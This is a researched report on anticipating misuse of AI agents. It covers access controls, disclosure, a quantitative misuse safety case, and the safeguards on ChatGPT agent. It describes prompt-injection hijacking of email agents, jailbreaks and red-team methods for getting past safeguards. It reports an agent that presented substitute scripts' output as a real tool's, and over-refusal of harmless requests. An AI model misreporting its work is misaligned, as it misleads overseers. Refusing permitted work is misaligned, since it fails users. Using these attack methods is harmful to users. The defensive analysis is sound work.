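# Anticipating misuse of AI agents: access controls, transparency and deployment decisions

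## What misuse of an AI agent is and what can be decided before release

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or other software. If someone asks an agent to book a flight, it books the flight, whereas an ordinary chatbot would explain how to do it. This ability also helps people who want to steal money, break into computers or harass somebody. The companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them therefore try to work out before release who might misuse an agent and how. They then decide who may use it, how much to disclose about it and what powers it will have, though most of these decisions disadvantage honest users in some way.

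### What makes a system an agent

The term has no settled definition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers. A workable one comes from Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, who catalogued 30 widely used agents and so had to settle which products counted. They required four properties:

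- **Autonomy.** The system does most of a task without continuous direction, though it may still depend on the user for critical decisions.
- **Goal complexity.** It takes a high-level objective and breaks it into smaller ones. In practice the authors looked for at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.
- **Environmental interaction.** It changes things outside the conversation, which requires write access to a computer and a choice of tools.
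- **Generality.** It copes with vague instructions and new tasks, and does more than one narrow job.

All four criteria are matters of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), one of the works these criteria draw on, grades goal complexity and generality by level.

For misuse, an agent's most important property is its ability to act on its surroundings. Suppose a fraudster wants the passwords of a hundred employees at a firm. A chatbot can write a convincing email, but the fraudster still has to find the addresses, put up a false login page, send the messages and answer the suspicious replies. Many would-be fraudsters will get stuck or bored before they finish. An agent with a browser, a mail account and a terminal could do much of that work as well. Staufer and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what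 they produce, whereas agents can cause it directly.

A safeguard that only catches harmful words is not enough for an AI agent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may refuse to describe malware and still run the command that downloads and starts it. It also cites the AgentHarm test, in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 48 to 55% of harmful tasks when it had tools, even without a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards). With a jailbreak template that worked across tasks, the figure rose to 73%. Much newer models have replaced GPT-4o, so these numbers are no guide to present agents, but they show that a model trained to refuse harmful questions could still carry out harmful tasks.

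### Misuse, mistakes and hijacking

A person misuses an AI agent by using it with intent to harm, or by knowingly having it do something forbidden. Agents also cause damage that nobody intended. For example, an email agent told to tidy an inbox may delete a contract, which is an error rather than misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, classifies such failures as malfunctions, separately from malicious use.

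Hijacking is harder to classify because the agent's user is a victim. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions, and the recipient's email agent follows them, collecting sensitive messages from the inbox and forwarding them to the attacker. Planting instructions in material an agent will read is called prompt injection. Some writers count this as misuse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for example, divides misuse into attackers running their own agents and attackers taking over other people's. The Forum treats hijacking as a security problem for agents whose users are honest.

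The Forum's division is more useful for release decisions because its categories need different remedies. Checking customers' identities may keep a known criminal from opening an account, but it doesn't protect an honest customer whose agent reads an email containing malicious instructions. Narrow permissions protect that customer and also limit the damage from mistakes. They don't stop a fraudster who runs his own agent, because he will grant it every permission it needs.

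### Dual use, uplift and marginal risk

Misuse is hard to prevent mainly because harmful requests often don't look harmful. A capability or request is dual use when it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Email, code execution and web browsing, which make an agent useful, are all dual use, and so is searching software for security flaws. An administrator who wants to fix the flaws and an intruder who wants to use them to break in may type the same sentence. They differ in purpose, which the text of a request may not reveal.

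Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's ability to cause a given harm. It depends heavily on what the person already knows. Expert-level laboratory instructions might help a novice a great deal but a trained virologist hardly at all. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Nobody knows exactly how much a shortage of materials still holds such novices back. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft government guideline, explains that this matters because serious harm usually takes a series of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. Someone who gets a lot of help with one task may still be unable to complete the others. An agent can help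 with more of the tasks when the crime is purely digital.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools, including other AI models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) built a framework on this idea for models that anyone can download, starting from the risk and defences that exist without them. Marginal risk differs from uplift, which compares what a person can do with and without the system, because it compares the world with and without the release. An agent might make an unskilled fraudster far more productive and still add almost nothing to the total risk if three free competing agents do the job equally well.

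Developers can rely too heavily on this argument. If each one compares its new system only with the last release, every increase in risk looks small and nobody takes responsibility for the total. The comparison also becomes outdated, because users can retrain a downloadable model after release and weaken its protections. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example. It also reports that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends weighing the likelihood of each harm as well as its size, in numbers where possible.

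### Who decides

The developer, which trains the model or builds the agent, acts first and makes most of the decisions. It chooses what the model learns, which requests it should refuse and who gets access. The deployer, which uses the agent in its own operations or offers it to customers, picks the tools and data, confines the agent to a closed environment if necessary, and keeps logs. Users set the task and grant permissions, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that each permission they grant increases the potential damage. Cloud companies, hosting platforms, toolmakers, outside evaluators and governments have smaller roles. A few legal regimes have begun to require some of these practices.

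Influence is very uneven along this chain. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so decisions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google affect most of the deployers further down. But those three companies know little about a deployer's customers. The deployer knows them better but usually cannot retrain the model.

### Access, transparency and deployment context

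Access is the oldest of the decisions. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels between a fully closed system and a fully open one. Much turns on whether the developer runs the model on servers it controls or hands over the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and alter a copy. For agents the main options come down to these:

| Option | Who can use the system | What the developer can still do | Main cost |
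|---|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's own staff | Everything | Outsiders get no benefit and cannot test the developer's claims |
| Verified access | Users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Revoke access | Honest people who cannot prove their purpose go without |
| Staged release | A small group, or a weaker version for everyone, then more | Stop between stages | Delay, while others may build the same thing |
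| Public release as a hosted service | Anyone who signs up | Monitor use, block requests, ban accounts | Some blocks hit harmless requests |
| Public release of the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Very little | No recall, and users can strip out safeguards |

Access restrictions affect legitimate users first, because they are the ones who obey them. Solaiman adds that restrictions have a political drawback, because whoever controls access gains power over who benefits. Restrictions can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. Solaiman still considers restricting access a useful barrier. How strict the restrictions should be depends partly on how much the developer trusts its own tests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests leaving a margin of safety between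 measured and tolerable risk, and making it wider where the harm would be severe or the risk estimate is uncertain. This margin also adds to the restrictions on legitimate users.

Transparency about an agent serves several groups. Users need to know what it can do with the permissions they give it, and outside experts need enough access to test the developer's claims. The public usually gets a system card, the developer's published account of a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Attackers read these documents too. For example, a developer may use a classifier, a separate AI system that judges requests or answers and can block them. A full description of what it blocks helps a bank decide whether to rely on it, but also helps a criminal decide what to rephrase. Saying nothing is also risky, because deployers cannot guard against weaknesses they don't know about. The U.S. AI Safety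 Institute advises developers to describe safeguards in as much detail as they can without making them ineffective, and to keep some sensitive material for national security authorities.

Deployment context covers the tools, data, customers and settings an agent gets. An agent can act on a malicious instruction only if it has a tool for the purpose, such as one that sends emails or cryptocurrency. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, makes this point and finds that risk grows as agents move from tools that observe to tools that act, and from low stakes to high. Restricting what an agent can do reduces the risk but also makes the agent less useful. In the Frontier Model Forum's email case, the deployer could let the agent read only mail from trusted senders, or write only to approved recipients. The first limit would prevent it from answering new customers. Asking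 the user to confirm each risky step preserves more of the agent's usefulness, but the safeguard fails if the user starts clicking "yes" without reading. Such limits bind only people who use an agent that someone else deploys, because anyone who runs a downloaded model is the deployer and can leave the limits off.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Developers were making such choices when AI agents barely existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. To gain time, OpenAI withheld the full model and released a much smaller one. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was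 right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

OpenAI released the remaining versions of GPT-2 over the next nine months: one with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what the company did between releases. It gave four research institutions early access to the larger models, after extensive negotiation over terms. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies.

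OpenAI staff also watched public forums for signs of misuse. They found discussion of it, mostly among people with little technical understanding, and attributed this to press coverage of the announcement. They found no working tools or campaigns, but conceded that this kind of monitoring would probably miss misuse by a government. OpenAI faced the disclosure dilemma here too, when it published a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, knowing that anyone who had the detector could use it to practise evasion.

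It is doubtful that the delay achieved much. OpenAI was already considering marginal risk in May, when it justified releasing the second model partly by saying that many others could train a similar one. Students at Brown University published a comparable model, in part to show that it was possible, and by November larger language models were publicly available. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the machine-learning engineer Chip Huyen, who thought at the time that a staged release was of little use for work so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent. The absence of misuse during the nine months does not show that the delay prevented it. No wave of misuse followed the full release either, which suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the model's danger.

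The fears proved more accurate than their timing. When OpenAI began offering GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, as a hosted service in 2020, it prepared for political disinformation and capped the length of outputs because influence campaigns had relied on long articles. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that such caps had little effect on violations in a pilot study. By then, the company had stopped hundreds of people attempting misuse, often for purposes it had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described AI manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

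Staged release remained uncommon. According to The Decoder, most developers tested their models, added safeguards and released them until April 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws.

Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, has been harder on the GPT-2 decision than many of its critics. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) concluded that every misuse on the list did happen, but mostly later, with far better systems and less effect than he had expected. OpenAI had pictured attackers as skilled as itself, but few exist, and misuse spread only once the tools became easy to use. He suspects that holding GPT-2 back provoked more copies than an open release would have. He roughly estimates that the cost of training such a model fell from perhaps $100,000 to at most $500 in five years,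 so no restriction on access could have lasted. He also criticizes OpenAI for having no experiment to support its worry about impersonation, though it did have a study on fake news.

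## A method for estimating misuse risk before release

When OpenAI held back GPT-2, it had little evidence for most of the misuses it feared. By 2025 developers had plenty of test results but had to work out how to base a release decision on them. If a skilled tester needs 50 hours to make a model explain something it should refuse to explain, whether the model is safe to release depends on who might want the explanation, how much time they have and what they could do without it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine test results with these factors in one calculation.

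### The argument a developer has to make

Several of the paper's authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and tries to break their safeguards, often in partnership with the companies that build them. In February 2025 AISI had published a five-step procedure, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom.
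2. List the safeguards. Some stop harmful answers, some keep people out of the system, and some keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, partly from outsiders.
4. Plan regular retests, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The hard part is deciding what is sufficient, and the procedure includes no standard for this. Clymer and colleagues offer one, the safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In a safety case, evidence supports narrow claims, which in turn support broader ones.

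The paper's hypothetical developer claims that its AI assistant, with safeguards on, adds less expected harm than some threshold, which could be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. To support this, it must show that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular path, that the safeguards keep the added risk below the threshold, and that the safeguards will stay in place. A novice is a person with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The paper doesn't name the harm, though parts of the argument mention pathogens. A developer needs such an argument only if its model would really help a novice without safeguards; otherwise, it can argue that the model isn't capable enough.

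### Measuring how long the safeguards hold

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers the path to harm. The developer hides the set from the staff who build the safeguards, so that they cannot tune the safeguards to it. Then a red team, people paid to attack the system, tries to get the model to fulfill the requests. Testers may reword a request, split it up, take the requests in any order, search the internet for jailbreaks, and buy jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them. Each answer gets a score between 0 (useless) and 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer combines these curves and extrapolates them to longer efforts.

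The estimate depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them by results and drop those who do badly. Nobody on the team should own shares in the company, since shareholders gain if the model passes. If the testers are better at breaking safeguards than a typical novice, the curve will understate how long a novice needs, which is safer than overstating it.

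Testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results become erratic. The developer therefore switches off account bans in the main test, tells testers when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the know-your-customer checks, which a company uses to verify people's identities before serving them. Experts then adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods, which the team cannot try. The developer needs to estimate the penalty only once for a given set of checks.

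The test also has to correct for patching. The developer in the paper retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, could run through the entire request set before the next patch. A real novice has laboratory work to do between requests, so they can use only a few answers a day and the jailbreak may be patched before they finish. In the test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

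### From hours to expected harm

To convert hours into risk, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. Experts estimate four things: the number of attempts per year (*a*), the damage a successful attempt does (*D*), how much time different novices will invest (a distribution, *f(t)*), and the chance of success for someone who has invested time *t* (a curve, *p(t)*). The expected harm per year is

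*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

For each amount of time a novice might spend trying, the developer multiplies the chance of success by the share of novices who spend that long. It then adds up the results and multiplies the total by the number of attempts and the damage.

The developer calculates *R* three times and changes only the success curve. For a world without the assistant, experts estimate the curve from what the harm would take today. For the unprotected assistant, they estimate it again in the light of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. The curve for the protected assistant is the unprotected curve, delayed by the time that getting past the safeguards takes. If a novice with free access would reach a certain chance of success after four months, and the safeguards cost two months, the novice reaches it after six. Subtracting the risk without the assistant from the risk with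 the protected assistant gives the uplift, which the developer compares with its threshold. (The formula printed in the paper for the no-assistant case contains the unprotected curve. This must be a slip, because the uplift could then never be positive.)

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 100 people a year set out to cause some serious harm. Eighty of them give up after one month, 15 after six months and five after 24 months. The safeguards cost each of them two months. All the figures in this table are invented:

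| | 80 people, 1 month | 15 people, 6 months | 5 people, 24 months | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.115 |
| Unprotected assistant | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 0.88 |
| Protected assistant | 0 | 1% | 9% | 0.60 |

Without the assistant, the expected number of successes is 15 × 0.1% + 5 × 2%, or 0.115 a year, about one every nine years. Releasing the assistant without safeguards raises this to 0.88. Releasing it with safeguards raises it to 0.60, an increase of 0.485. A developer who accepts up to 0.5 added successes a year would release the assistant with safeguards, but one who accepts only 0.1 would not.

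With the safeguards, the 80 people who have only a month run out of time, and their expected successes fall from 0.08 to zero. Expected successes halve for the 15 who last six months, from 0.30 to 0.15. The five persistent people lose only two of their 24 months, and their expected successes drop from 0.50 to 0.45. These five account for more than 70% of the risk that the protected assistant adds, and another month or two of delay would have little effect on them. A developer worried about them would do better to shut them out or to support measures outside the AI system, such as hardening critical infrastructure, which Clymer and colleagues mention. Such hardening would appear in the calculation as less damage or a lower chance of success.

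### After release

No red team can match the number of people who will try to break a model once it is released. The developer therefore keeps its red team testing after release, lets it use any jailbreaks that appear online, and keeps updating the risk estimate. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to respond, normally by repairing the safeguards that failed and in an extreme case by restricting access. This process assumes that the developer still controls the system, so for a model whose weights are public, the developer has to test the worst case instead.

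To see whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers still needed time for the rest of the work. They call the one-month limit arbitrary and concede it would be far too slow for a harm that takes only days. They also assume the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse. That seems optimistic, since news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise never have tried.

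### How much of it is guesswork

Testers can measure how long it takes to get past safeguards, while experts estimate the number of attackers, their patience and the damage they would do. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. They recommend cautious estimates, but not so cautious that the method repeatedly raises false alarms and burdens companies needlessly.

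Small changes in these guesses can greatly change the estimate. If ten of the 100 people in the invented example lasted 24 months and only 75 gave up after one month, the protected assistant would add 0.835 successes a year instead of 0.485. A survey of would-be attackers probably couldn't distinguish those two populations.

The number of attackers and the damage per success multiply all three risk figures equally, so they don't affect the share of the added risk that the safeguards remove (37% in the example). A developer could therefore compare two sets of safeguards without knowing either number. But it needs both to compare the risk with a threshold, and the decision to release depends on that comparison.

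Anthropic concluded that nobody could yet make such an estimate with confidence. In May 2025, the month the safety case came out, it put stricter protections on its latest model to keep people with basic scientific training from using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it had no solid real-world statistics to quantify the risk, so it set a qualitative goal of putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm.

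Experiments can replace some of the guesses. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) argues that safety researchers should measure uplift directly, in studies with people. AISI has run such studies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI reported that people without scientific training who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

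Anthropic also tested a jailbroken model, in a study that gave 24 novices up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a virus. The eight with an unprotected model did significantly better than the eight with only internet search, but the eight with a protected model and an expert's jailbreak did no better than the internet group. This suggests a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, but the groups were very small, and Anthropic warned against extending the result to other jailbreaks. AISI's jailbreaks, by contrast, produced answers almost as accurate as those of an unprotected model. Studies like these can improve the success curves, but they cannot show how many people would try to cause harm or how long they would persist.

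The developer must also decide whether the world "without the assistant" contains its rivals' assistants. If it does, the estimate has the known weakness of marginal risk, which is that total risk can grow unnoticed. Anthropic avoided this in 2025 by measuring added harm against the tools that attackers had in 2023. Its risk report of August 2026 covers both absolute and marginal risk, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

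### Skilled attackers

Restricting the method to novices leaves out criminal groups and governments. This may be defensible for biological weapons, since specialists may need the assistant less, but it is much harder to defend for computer crime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine types of cyberattack and found no consistent tendency for AI to help less skilled attackers more than skilled ones. An estimate that covered only novices could miss much of the added harm.

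Murray and colleagues also account for AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one launches and the damage per attack, all of which Clymer and colleagues hold fixed. Each of these contributed to the added risk in at least some of their scenarios. This approach is more realistic but requires more guessing. When nine security experts estimated the effects of AI for one scenario, they disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

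### Agents that do the work

Clymer and colleagues had in mind an assistant that answers questions while a person does the work. Several of their assumptions fail when the system is an agent.

In the model, AI affects risk only through the time an attacker has to invest. But an agent can work unattended, and a user with money can pay for more of its work. AISI reported in 2026 that agents solve harder tasks when testers raise the limit on computing power. For agents, the success curve should therefore depend on the attacker's money as well as their time.

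The model also fixes the number of attempts per year, but one person can run many agents at the same time. If each of the five persistent attackers in the invented example could run ten independent attempts in parallel, each with the same chance of success, their expected successes would rise from 0.45 to 4.5 a year, even though the safeguards were as hard to get past as before. The assumption that a novice cannot use more than a few answers a day also fails, because an agent can act on each answer immediately.

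The one-month limit works because the harm takes months, and Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle faster threats. They also acknowledge that the method suits harms that can be carried out in only a few ways. Cybercrime can be committed in too many ways for any set of test requests to cover. They suggest testing requests that are especially easy to get past the safeguards or that look almost harmless. If users can't get those through, they probably can't get the rest through either.

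One piece of evidence in the safety case depends on the system not being an agent. Clymer and colleagues dismiss the danger that the model itself might occasionally misbehave, partly because the assistant "cannot cause large-scale harm autonomously". A developer of agents would have to prove that this is true of its own system or leave the claim out of its safety case.

The developer could still adapt the method by giving the red team whole tasks to get done, instead of requests, and scoring how much of each task the agent completed. Results for text alone are a poor substitute. AISI found in 2026 that text-based models gave fraudsters only limited practical help, but it tested only what the models wrote.

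### What AISI and Anthropic have done since

No developer appears to have published a release decision based on the full calculation. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) presents the safety case as one path among several, and the institute expected developers to adapt it. AISI's list of its red-team work, which runs to late November 2026, includes no revised version of the safety case or the principles. Researchers cite the safety case, for example in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to Murray and colleagues' paper, and in the November 2025 update to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

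Parts of the approach are nevertheless in use. AISI compares safeguards by how long its experts take to break them. Its trends report describes tests of two models released six months apart. The experts broke one model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known jailbreak, while the other took more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against most heavily, and safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to break. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that AISI's testers had extracted hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

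These times are short by the standards of the uplift model, since seven hours would hardly delay an attempt that lasts months. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but a novice may be able to use one that somebody else has published. Automation could cut the time further. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. AISI also cautions that getting an answer from a model may not indicate risk, since the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

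Anthropic's 2025 report broadly resembles the safety case. It also assumes that novices need weeks or months of help, and it sets a 30-day limit for corrective action if its argument weakens. In a public challenge using an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, 339 testers got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50, so an equally skilled attacker would need little more than a week of full-time work.

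Anthropic therefore relied heavily on fast repairs. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in five to ten, so an attacker who needed months of help would keep losing access. To learn of jailbreaks early, it pays people who report them, with rewards of up to $26,000 in 2025, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists continuous assessment of the safeguards among its aims. Fast repairs can also block more requests from honest users, which the uplift model does not account for. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless requests it blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of advanced biology questions.

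Clymer and colleagues support the claim that safeguards will stay in place with the developer's own commitments and the judgement that outsiders are unlikely to be able to remove them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats by contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This gap arose without any outsider removing the safeguards, and a red team attacking the public service would probably never have found it. A developer that relies on such a claim needs records showing that the safeguards run wherever people use the model.

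## ChatGPT agent: limits built into an agent that operates a web browser

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent for paying subscribers in July 2025. This mode of the chatbot carried out tasks on its own computer, using a web browser, a terminal and apps that the user connected, such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. Anyone with a subscription could use the agent, so OpenAI knew little about its users' purposes and relied mostly on limiting what the agent would do.

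### Two earlier agents

Anthropic had released a similar ability as a public test in October 2024. Its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked at screenshots, moved the cursor and typed. It completed only 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work on which people generally score 70 to 75%. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* gives this weakness as a reason to release early, because the company could find safety problems before a more dangerous model had the same ability. With a US election approaching, Anthropic monitored requests for election-related activity. It also steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites, although people often do these things for legitimate reasons.

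OpenAI was more cautious about access when it launched Operator, a browser agent, in January 2025, starting with a small group of users. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts the risks by source: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, or a website with content meant to trick the model. Operator refused to trade stocks or make bank transactions, and asked for confirmation before actions such as sending an email.

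OpenAI had tested an unprotected version of Operator on 100 everyday tasks. It made 13 errors, five of them severe or hard to undo, such as emailing the wrong person. Confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. Operator also refused 97% of a set of harmful tasks written for agents. But it refused many harmless requests too, passing OpenAI's standard test for needless refusals 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

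### The misuses OpenAI foresaw

ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with a terminal and more data, and reached far more people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the main misuses the company expected and how the agent did in tests:

| Misuse | Main limits | Result in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and other non-violent crime | Trained refusals, blocked websites, account bans | Safe answers in 82.6% of difficult conversations |
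| Gambling and buying regulated goods | Trained refusals, blocked websites | 97% refused |
| High-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | Trained refusals | 89% refused |
| Finding or inferring private personal data | Trained refusals | 98.5% refused |
| Deciding on housing, jobs or credit from sensitive data | Trained refusals | Passed 10 of 10 manual tests |
| Help with biological weapons | Trained refusals, automatic blocking, account bans | Safe answers to 87.9% of experts' attacks, before automatic blocking |

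The fraud figure comes from conversations, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have carried out a fraud. For most of the other refusal rates, OpenAI published a percentage without saying how many tasks it had tested. The agent refused a smaller share of high-stakes financial tasks than a version of Operator built on OpenAI's o3 model, which had refused 98% of them.

The agent could make ordinary purchases, but it was supposed to ask the user first. In tests it asked before 91% of the actions that required confirmation, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. It asked before every financial transaction and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. On sensitive sites, such as email and banking, a feature called watch mode paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.

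OpenAI added further limits in case a malicious web page hijacked the agent. The terminal could download only images, certain datasets and related information, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not extract personal details from it. In tests of the visual browser, the agent disregarded 95% of irrelevant instructions, compared with 89% for the o3 version of Operator. But it resisted only 67% of attacks that required it to fetch private data, compared with 75% for Operator. Those tests covered only the model, without the monitors and confirmations that surrounded it.

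### Why OpenAI rated the agent High in biology

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, requires extra safeguards for any model with "High" capability in biology, defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but applied the rating as a precaution. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements might together take a model across it. The precaution guards against this gradual build-up, which marginal-risk comparisons can miss.

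Tests of ChatGPT agent's biological capabilities gave mixed results. It was no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, and outside experts found that it did not help significantly more than existing resources in designing new biological threats. It was better at finding obscure information. On ten questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that depended on searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. It also partly succeeded at a simulated task that involved evading a control to obtain a pathogen. When it failed to install a biological design tool, however, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

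Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent without trained refusals. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, especially for people with laboratory experience. But its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI applied several safeguards because of the High rating. It trained the agent to refuse any help with weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use biology. A fast classifier checked all traffic for biological content and passed anything it found to a slower reasoning model, which could block an answer. OpenAI also looked for dangerous users to ban, offered rewards for jailbreaks and protected the model's weights against theft. *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this was the first time OpenAI's case for a system's safety rested on its safeguards. Until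 then, the company could argue that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities.

In OpenAI's tests, the classifier recognised 96% of biological content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the disallowed material in a deliberately difficult set. Experts' attacks got an unsafe answer from the agent itself 12.1% of the time. If the three layers failed independently, only about 2.4% of those attacks would succeed. The real figure could be much higher, because the test sets differed and a skilled attacker looks for a jailbreak that defeats all the layers together. AISI found seven such universal attacks on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched them. AISI had help that ordinary attackers would lack, including access to the blocking model's reasoning.

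OpenAI also tested whether the agent helped novices by giving people without a background in biology one-hour quizzes about making two biological agents. On one quiz, people with ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5%, compared with 44.7% for people with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On the other, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%, respectively. OpenAI concluded that the agent, with its safeguards on, had no large effect. That conclusion is fair, but the study was too small to detect a modest effect. The quizzes also lasted only an hour, whereas OpenAI expected a real attacker to keep asking questions for weeks or months.

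These precautions hindered biologists with legitimate questions. About a third of the reasoning model's alarms in the difficult set were false, and OpenAI's red team reported 25 needless refusals. OpenAI said it preferred to block too much and was preparing a less restricted version for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences.

ChatGPT agent did not receive the same rating for hacking. It performed about as well as o3, and neither could complete a simulated attack on a small online shop's network without being given part of the solution. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all GPT-5.6 models in the High category for both biology and cybersecurity.

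### When the user has bad intentions

Asking the user to confirm an action prevents harm only if the user objects to that harm. Suppose a thief gets into somebody's bank account and tells ChatGPT agent to move the money. Training makes the agent refuse most requests of this kind, but if it doesn't refuse, it asks whether to go ahead, and the thief says yes. The same question might stop an honest customer from paying the wrong person. OpenAI listed confirmations as a defence against mistakes and prompt injection, but not against users who ask for harmful tasks.

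OpenAI listed watch mode, which stops the agent when the user looks away, as a defence against malicious users. It probably helps a little because it takes up their time. A thief cannot, for example, leave ten agents searching stolen mailboxes overnight. But watch mode applied only to sensitive sites, so someone posting fake advertisements might never have triggered it.

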